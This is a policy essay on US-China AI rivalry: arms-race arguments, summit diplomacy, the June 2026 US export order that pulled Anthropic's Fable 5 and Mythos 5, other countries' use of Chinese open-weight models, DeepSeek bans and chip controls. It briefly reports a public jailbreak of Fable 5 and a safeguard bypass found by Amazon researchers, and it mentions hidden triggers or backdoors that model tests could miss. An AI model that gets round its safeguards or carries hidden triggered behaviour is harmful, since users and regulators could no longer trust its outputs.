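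It is less clear that talk of a race caused the weak rules. A company that wants free training data has a reason to oppose copyright limits even if China has no AI industry, and it would presumably find another argument if it couldn't cite China. Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that many who promote the race stand to profit from it, which supports this doubt as well as his own case. The later steps are even harder to test, because the two governments distrusted each other long before either cared about AI.

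### Whether winning would be safe

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, racing to build it is self-defeating. A country about to lose the race might attack first, and the winner might lose control of the system it had built. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

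They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma instead of the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government gives a value to each of four outcomes:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | *R* | *S* |
| It races | *T* | *P* |

In a prisoner's dilemma *T* is higher than *R*, and *P* is higher than *S*, so the government does better by racing whatever the other country does. Katzke and Futerman think that *R* is higher than *T*, because even a country that raced alone could lose control of its AI. The right choice then depends on *q*, the chance that the other country will hold back. Holding back is better if

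$$q > \frac{P - S}{(R - T) + (P - S)}$$

With made-up values of 4 for *R*, 3 for *T*, 2 for *P* and 0 for *S*, the government should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. Inspections that exposed cheating early would reduce the harm of being the only one to hold back. If they raised *S* to 1, the required confidence would fall to one half. This is why proposals for such agreements focus so much on verification.

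The argument depends heavily on how dangerous winning would be. Someone confident that the leading country could control its AI will put *T* above *R*, and then no amount of trust justifies holding back. Someone who expects AI to be useful but not decisive has little reason to accept either the case for a race or this case against it.

### The cost of slowing alone

The usual argument against slowing AI development is that China would take the lead if American developers slowed down and Chinese ones didn't. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing artificial general intelligence first. Bessent called the lead of American labs the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

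*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* reports a related objection to restrictions on powerful models from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, limiting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious users elsewhere. That is a good argument against relying on American safeguards alone, but it concerns access to existing models and does not show that developers should skip tests on new ones.

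The reply is right about a long pause by one country but much weaker about a short one. At the end of 2026, American models were about three months ahead on the measures that favor China most. A one-month delay for safety work would use up about a third of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down, because those that distill American models would have to wait longer for new ones to copy. But repeated delays would add up, and the leader cannot be sure how large its lead is.

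Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. As Roytburg noted, this undercuts the industry's claim that it is in a race it cannot escape. But American companies also compete with each other. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that they are the main participants in the race, an agreement with China would not be enough to slow it, and Washington would also have to restrain its own companies.

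The reply also does not count against slowing down together, because someone can believe that the United States should not pause alone and still want both countries to agree to limit the most dangerous work.

### What the two governments have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then, and noted that the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

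Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. The Carnegie Endowment had supported putting AI on the agenda, arguing that Chinese models would soon match Mythos's hacking ability and that either country's models could be misused anywhere. Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* reported that in June the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation.

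Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the teams discussed AI during their trade consultations. This gives AI senior attention but also makes it easier for either side to exchange safety commitments for concessions on tariffs or chips.

Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", its name for all AI. Neither announcement defines "incident". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US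 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi described their positions on AI differently. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After meeting Xi on November 19, Trump said they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Three days before the meeting,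 his administration had tightened its chip controls again.

In the most specific commitment, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said on November 20. He then described it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target in it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

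None of these commitments limits how capable a model may become, and none of the announcements provides for inspections. The commitments could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American agent broke into a Chinese network by accident and Beijing took it for an attack. The verification that Katzke and Futerman's argument requires is a much larger step. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments work up to it, starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

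## Why other countries may welcome Chinese competition

Most governments will never lead the world in AI, so they have to decide whose models to rely on and on what terms. Many describe their goal as AI sovereignty, the ability to use and govern AI without depending on a single foreign supplier or government. Capable models from a second country can reduce that dependence, even if buyers distrust that country's government.

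### What buyers gain

Price is the most obvious attraction. In June 2026, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). At those prices, a tax office whose chatbot wrote 100 million tokens a month would pay $348 for DeepSeek's model or $5,000 for Anthropic's. The comparison probably overstates the saving, because Fable 5 was a much stronger model and might finish a hard task in fewer attempts. But companies choose models for the job at hand rather than their leaderboard rank, and so often prefer cheaper Chinese ones, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

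Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said in July 2025 that "innovations such as DeepSeek are very welcome" because they bring down costs (Fortune, 2025).

Open weights also let a country adapt a model to its own languages. Computer Weekly reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama handle English and the main European languages well but often struggle with Southeast Asian ones. A local team with the weights can train the model further on Khmer or Javanese text without waiting for a foreign company to see a market for it. American open-weight models allow this too, but in late 2026 the best of them was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one.

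A ministry that runs a model on its own machines keeps its citizens' data at home, and no foreign government can switch that copy off. Being able to do this also gives the ministry some bargaining power with an American supplier, provided the supplier believes the ministry would switch. The ministry can ask for a lower price, a local data center or a guarantee of continued service.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

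Until June 2026, protection against an American cut-off was mostly a theoretical benefit. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which had stronger hacking abilities, only to a limited group of organizations that defend computer systems.

*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure on X published a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 on June 10. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had also found a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the US Treasury secretary about it.

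On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order covering two of its AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Older Claude models kept working. Stanciuc reported that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips.

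Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

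Most customers could fall back on an older Claude model or GPT-5.5, but organizations defending banks, hospitals and power grids lost access to Mythos, which was harder to replace. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to it through Anthropic's early-access program, Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) names NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those that lost access without notice, but also describes ENISA as still negotiating for access days earlier.

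American allies were not exempt. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported. European officials had to negotiate with Washington because Anthropic could not restore the service on its own authority.

In late June, the US government let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

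Foreign buyers still faced uncertainty after the models returned. OpenAI had just limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Fortune (2026) concluded that the United States was still running "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models. A company in Osaka that wants the best American model now has to consider both the price and whether Washington will allow the sale.

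### Whether Washington had a "kill switch"

The French legislator Philippe Latombe called the withdrawal a clear case of a "kill switch", a way for Washington to shut off services that Europe relies on. Euronews made this fear the headline of its summit coverage, *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026).

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks the label is wrong. According to press reports he cites, US officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone. They had no obvious law for quickly ordering a full withdrawal. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, not recalling products. Officials could use export controls immediately, but those apply to foreigners. On this reading, officials wanted a general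 shutdown, and the order singled out foreigners because of the law they used. The United States drew a similar distinction in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but not its use at home.

Christakis still criticizes the order, which barred a French hospital's security team from using a tool for finding flaws but, as worded, did not apply to American criminals. A former US official called it "absurd" that Washington allowed exports of advanced chips to China while stopping Canadians in the United States from using a leading model.

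His account of the motive is persuasive, since a plan to punish Europe would hardly have begun with a request to cut off Americans too. The hospital lost the tool whatever the motive was, but the motive helps predict what Washington will do next. Its allies can expect occasional short interruptions if it withdraws models only over security flaws, but they would be at risk in every dispute if it also did so in quarrels over tariffs or territory. The June order is evidence only of withdrawals over security flaws, though it showed that Washington could also withdraw models in a quarrel.

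The immediate economic damage was probably small. A week into the withdrawal, AI Frontiers argued that most European businesses did not need the strongest models, and correctly predicted that access would return. It made an exception for cyber defense, where a short delay in finding a flaw can let an attacker exploit it first.

### Who gained from it

Chinese developers quickly used the withdrawal in their marketing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and posted that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose more than 30% in Hong Kong on June 15. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows technology policy, told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely" explore models from outside the United States, including capable open models from China.

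It is less clear whether many buyers switched because of the order. Gordon reported that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the withdrawal. But the order arrived late on a Friday, so most of that week's use came before it. The rise in Z.ai's share price shows what investors expected, and it may be partly due to the new model.

Most politicians who spoke up wanted domestic models instead. South Korea had already launched a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and the founder of the start-up Upstage called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defense, which would reduce its dependence on Anthropic but not on the US government.

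### Singapore

Of the governments discussed here, Singapore has gone furthest in building a national project on Chinese weights. Its S$70 million language model program has produced two model families, according to the digital ministry's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (MDDI, 2025). One, SEA-LION, is for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025, its developer, the national program AI Singapore, released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

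TechNode (2025) reported that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. For Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, Alibaba added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3% of the original training data. This gives a rough idea of how much work a country avoids by starting from someone else's weights. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025), the model ranked first among open models of under 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages, and it runs on an ordinary laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The laptop claim is plausible if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, because the model's 32 billion parameters would then take up 16 gigabytes.

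Singapore added a Chinese supplier without dropping the American ones, although TechNode described the release as a move away from Meta's models. The government agency IMDA lists Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama as well as Qwen among the models SEA-LION builds on, and GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts four foundations in all. AI Singapore has kept using Qwen, and its later *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* is built on Qwen3.6.

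Cost is one reason for this approach. Teo said in May 2026 that Singapore "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI", according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride* (2026). Staying open to both sides also brings in investment. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026) reports that Singapore announced the same month that OpenAI would open its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States there, an investment of more than US$234 million.

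After the withdrawal, a member of parliament asked how the government would secure access to frontier models and how far behind the frontier Singapore could acceptably be. The ministry replied on July 7 that access was "helpful for specific use cases", including advanced research (MDDI, 2026). This was calmer than most European politicians' responses. Singapore's government already had a regional model it could run itself, so it had less reason to panic over losing a better one for three weeks.

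SEA-LION's high score for regional languages does not measure how it handles politics. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights, sometimes gave Beijing's position on Taiwan. Several Southeast Asian countries dispute China's claims in the South China Sea, so the developers that have adopted SEA-LION would be wise to ask it about the disputed waters before using it in schools or newsrooms.

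### India

India had more to lose commercially. It was Anthropic's second-largest market, and the day before the order, the technology company Tata Consultancy Services had announced plans to train 50,000 employees on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

Indian business leaders disagreed about what to do. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller open models, including Chinese ones. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the technology company Infosys, called for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. That annual amount would be nearly five times the total budget the government approved for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024. Hemant Mohapatra of the investment firm Lightspeed thought talent and computing power mattered more than money.

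The government has mostly taken a third course, supporting Indian developers while seeking firmer promises from Washington. Outlook Business reported that the government had already chosen 12 companies to build Indian models. One candidate, Sarvam, has released open models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Business Today (2026) reported that Sarvam's chief executive responded to the withdrawal by warning against mistaking access for ownership. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that the IT ministry also began building its own ability to test critical software instead of waiting for Anthropic's strongest model.

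S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, raised the problem with US officials at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains that India joined in February 2026. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*. Krishnan received an assurance that access, once given, would continue. But he also said that countries need "at least three or four reliable and trusted sources" of important technologies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. He may have wanted both because a spoken assurance is easy to withdraw.

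China is unlikely to be one of those trusted sources. India's government does not want to turn to Chinese models or hardware, according to Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability*. Pax Silica also aims to reduce dependence on China for critical minerals. So India shares the fear of an American cut-off but, at least officially, rejects Chinese technology as the solution. Indian start-ups can still download Qwen, and some business leaders would encourage them to.

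Building Indian models doesn't make India independent of the United States either. The Biden administration put India in a restricted tier for advanced chips. The Trump administration replaced that rule with case-by-case reviews that can take months. An interim deal in February 2026 eased the problem, but Business Today (2026) noted that a later US government could change the policy. Just Security reports that some Indian defense companies are responding by designing software that can run on older or domestically made chips.

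### The European Union and Britain

The EU gets more than four fifths of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to official figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The withdrawal of Mythos angered politicians who otherwise agree on little. In France, the conservative Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

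The proposed remedy was usually Mistral, the EU's strongest AI developer, a French company that was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at the time. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) that the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence. None of the leaders whom Nolan and Christakis quote proposed relying on China.

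The European Commission published a technology sovereignty package nine days before the withdrawal. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for technologies its hospitals and power grids need. The package aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in chips, data centers, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, but the Commission has not settled who will pay. Even fully funded, it would average $49 billion a year. Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, according to AI Frontiers, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

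The buying rules are also modest. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement, and any supplier could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, who leads an initiative to promote European technology, called the package "very feeble" and accused the Commission of weakening it under American pressure.

Some Europeans argued against pursuing frontier models. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was "better off without these models" because of their security risks. Christakis and AI Frontiers both reject this because European defenders need strong models to find flaws before attackers do. Sandra Wachter, a technology scholar at Oxford, made a better case for restraint. She favors smaller, efficient models that need fewer data centers, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth the expense.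 Her approach would suit most office work but not cyber defense, where small differences in ability can decide who finds a flaw first.

Britain treated the withdrawal as a military as well as a commercial matter. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the strongest models were already used in drones and cyber security and that national security was now "a question of our AI capability". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users got no exemption.

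### The United Arab Emirates and Uganda

The United Arab Emirates has combined American hardware with Chinese model weights. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the US and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. That September, MBZUAI, a state-funded university in the city, released K2 Think, a reasoning model it had developed with G42 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The university ran the model on chips from the American company Cerebras.

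Washington had demanded distance from Chinese hardware, but free Chinese weights were harder to object to, and they saved MBZUAI from training a base model. The university has since used its own base model, so a country with enough money and chips can use Chinese weights as a temporary step. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that he expected ambitious Middle Eastern economies to build their own models after the Anthropic order.

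Open-weight Chinese models also appeal to countries with far less money. In 2025, Sunbird AI, a nonprofit in Kampala, Uganda, released two models called Sunflower, built by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further to understand most of the country's many languages. Its researchers argued that large developers support the most widely spoken African languages first and leave the others behind. Because Qwen3's weights are open, a small organization could build on it without a government's budget. The nonprofit chose Qwen3 itself, so the choice is little evidence of what the Ugandan government thinks of Beijing.

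### The rival offers

The United States is trying to sell other countries a complete "American AI stack". An executive order of July 2025 set up an export program for chips, servers, models, security software and industry-specific applications, according to the Singapore research institute ISAS (2026). Senior US officials promoted the program at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future*). The bundle is convenient for countries with few technical staff and includes advanced chips that China cannot match, but it also lets one government interrupt every part of the system.

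China's main offer is its open models, which anyone can use without an agreement between governments. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi Jinping repeated the theme of sharing in a speech in Shanghai a year later. Poorer countries have good reason to want a say in the rules, and American diplomacy has concentrated on allies and exports. But a body that Beijing founded and hosted could also help it spread its view that governments should control information.

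The Anthropic order weakened the case for relying on American AI. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that by acting alone, the US might gain leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

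The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, wrote that Washington's demand for early access to new models "closely mirrors the Chinese approach" of state control. The comparison is fair with respect to control over releases, but it leaves out the political tests that Chinese chatbots have to pass.

Some countries do not want to depend on either the United States or China for AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, has warned of "two hegemons who each control part of the world". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. AI Frontiers suggests as a model the Eurofighter, a jet that several European governments bought and built together. It adds that these countries already have bargaining power, because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South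 Korea and Taiwan. That power is most effective if they act together, but so far they have few ways to do so.

### Trust in the two governments

Neither the United States nor China has much of an advantage in public opinion. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in the spring of 2025, a median of 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the EU.

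These answers are about regulation, so they don't show which country's models people would use. They also predate the Anthropic order by more than a year, and that order may have reduced the United States' lead. But they make it unlikely that countries choose Chinese models because their citizens trust Beijing. A simpler explanation fits Singapore and Uganda, which is that the models were free, good at local languages and open to modification.

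### Two suppliers or two dependencies

A second supplier protects a country only if it can do the first one's work. Suppose a hospital uses an American and a Chinese model, and each has a probability *p* of becoming unavailable in a given year, independently of the other. If either model can take over all the work, the hospital is in trouble only when both fail. If it uses one for reading scans and the other for patient records, and cannot swap them, it is in trouble when either fails:

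$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 \qquad P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1-(1-p)^2$$

With a made-up *p* of 5%, the first probability is 0.25% and the second is 9.75%, almost twice the risk of relying on a single supplier for everything. The arrangement would be a safeguard only if the hospital had tested the second model and practiced switching to it.

How the hospital gets the Chinese model matters as much. If it uses DeepSeek's hosted service, Beijing could order a cut-off just as Washington did. Beijing has already discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. Only a downloaded copy gives the protection Z.ai was advertising in June, and it covers only versions already released.

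A downloaded copy still needs chips to run. The laptop version of SEA-LION needs very few, but the largest Chinese models need racks of advanced processors. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. A chip embargo works more slowly than an order to switch off a service, because installed chips keep running. The embargo would hurt a country when it needed to add or replace chips. The risks of relying on the two suppliers are also partly linked, since a crisis over Taiwan could disrupt chip supplies for everyone.

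A Chinese model could not have replaced everything foreign users lost in June. Z.ai's open models reportedly took until September to match April's Mythos model at building working attacks. Defenders also need this skill to judge which flaws are dangerous. An open alternative may therefore be a good substitute right away for ordinary work, but only after some months for cyber defense.

### Objections to Chinese models

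Some governments and civil society groups think these advantages are not worth the risks. Euroconsumers, a coalition of European consumer groups, complained to Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 about how DeepSeek's service handled personal data, and several governments have since restricted its use. Estonia's intelligence service has warned about propaganda in DeepSeek's answers. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, has published tests in which Chinese models denied that Taiwan governs itself.

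Running a Chinese model on domestic servers addresses most of the concern about personal data, but not the concern about propaganda. How much the propaganda matters depends on the country and the task. A Ugandan health worker translating a leaflet is unlikely to encounter Beijing's view of Taiwan, but a Taiwanese school using the same model for history lessons would soon encounter it.

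## What governments have done about Chinese models

Most government restrictions on Chinese models apply only to the government's own computers and purchases, so businesses and the public can still use the models. The United States also limits which chips Chinese developers can buy, to slow the development of their models.

### Bans on DeepSeek

The first bans came within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 and were mainly about users' data. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data at the end of that month, and Australia banned its products from federal government devices in early February. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked the service on their computers the same month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea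 also suspended new downloads of the app until April.

American states acted against Chinese models before the federal government did. On February 11, 2025, Virginia followed Texas and New York in restricting DeepSeek, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's ban covers state employees and contractors using state equipment, and anyone on a state wireless network, including visitors. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models.

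The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated July 24, 2026, but did not appear in the Federal Register until October 20. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended about four weeks before the order was published. The order exempts national security systems, though a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence agencies' national security systems.

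DHS's reasons are mostly about DeepSeek's own service: its servers are in China, it collects personal information, and researchers found serious flaws in its iPhone app. But the order also bans other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That presumably includes a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American machines and sends nothing to China. Only one of DHS's reasons clearly applies to such a product, which is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

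The order also doesn't cover Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, whose hosted services raise the same questions about data. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, has a bill to close this gap. His No Adversarial AI Act would ban any foreign adversary's models from federal systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

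American companies may still use any of these models. In October 2026, Chinese models were the three most used on OpenRouter, measured in tokens.

### Finding out what a product is built on

Banning one company's app does not protect people from slanted answers or hidden behavior in other companies' products built on Chinese models. Governments have tried to address this by testing the models and requiring companies to disclose which ones they use.

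CAISI has tested several Chinese models for the US government, but its tests could miss behavior that a secret trigger sets off. Tests of an original model also reveal little about products built on a modified version. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, told Reuters that it had "substantially retrained" its version of Alibaba's Qwen for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Someone would have to test that version separately to know whether the retraining worked.

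In November 2026, the US Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed it but said that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own machines.

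European users have no such protection. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but not whose model it is built on. Colville and colleagues warn that Europeans could therefore receive Chinese government narratives without knowing where they came from. The researchers also write that the loose licenses of Chinese open models let companies avoid disclosing the original model's name. This is generally true, but Moonshot's license for Kimi K2 requires the largest commercial products to display the name. European companies are open to using Chinese models. In a survey of 292 European AI users in the first half of 2025, 87% were willing to use them.

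Any disclosure rule would have to define a Chinese model, which is difficult. Cursor's Composer 2 would clearly count because its maker built it on Moonshot's weights. Other cases are less clear. The San Francisco company CTGT copied only a narrow skill from DeepSeek into American weights, without the political censorship. NVIDIA used material generated with Chinese models to post-train one of its Nemotron models, yet Reuters lists Nemotron among the American alternatives. A rule limited to weights would miss some Chinese influence, but extending it to training data could make it apply to much of the American industry.

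Disclosure would help most when someone discovers a fault. If researchers found a backdoor in a version of Qwen, a hospital could check whether its software used that version. Disclosure would help ordinary users much less, because they could not tell from the name "Qwen" on a website whether the chatbot would answer a question about Taiwan fairly.

### Public support for other open models

Restrictions alone would leave companies with fewer cheap, adaptable models to choose from. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, therefore want the government to support American ones. On November 20, 2026, they asked President Trump to give developers of open-weight models access to federal computers and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They argued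 that government use would make private buyers more confident. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

American companies already offer several open-weight models, including Nemotron, Amazon's Ergo, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Reflection AI's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Free time on federal computers would lower the cost of training better ones. But Chinese developers have attracted customers partly by publishing strong models often, and the subsidy would have to continue through many releases for American companies to match that. The subsidy also would not give a company a reason to publish its best model when it could charge for access instead.

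Europe's public efforts are smaller. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its training data and code. Outsiders can inspect that data, which they cannot do with Qwen or Kimi. But Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters, and a business that needs a strong coding assistant is unlikely to accept Apertus instead. Europeans have also proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore, which would spread the cost of a larger model.

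### Chip controls and company lists

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and changed the limits several times. By late 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the best chip a Chinese company could buy with a license, and in mid-November the Trump administration tightened the controls again.

*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* lists three chip bills that the Select Committee wants Congress to pass. The AI OVERWATCH Act would replace the current review process with a requirement for export licenses for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern. The SCALE Act would base export limits on what China can make, so that American companies could not sell China advanced chips that it cannot yet produce in quantity. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control cloud access to chips in the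 same way as exports. Without that power, it is much harder to stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in a Malaysian data center, for example, because no chip enters China.

The committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* also recommends working with allies first, then using American rules to close any remaining gaps. One of these, the foreign direct product rule, lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. It can apply to a factory in another country without that country's consent, which makes it powerful but unpopular with allies.

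Washington also restricts individual companies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send it American technology. The list does not restrict what Americans may download from a company, and Z.ai was still publishing its weights for anyone to use 17 months after it was listed. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the department also considered listing several Chinese AI labs in 2025. It overstates the effect of such a listing when it says this would effectively block American access to the labs' technology without a license.

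The listing does not seem to have held Z.ai back much either. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came slightly closer to the American frontier than V4 Pro from DeepSeek, which was not on the list. A comparison of two models is not conclusive, but the result is unsurprising because the general chip controls already apply to every developer in China.

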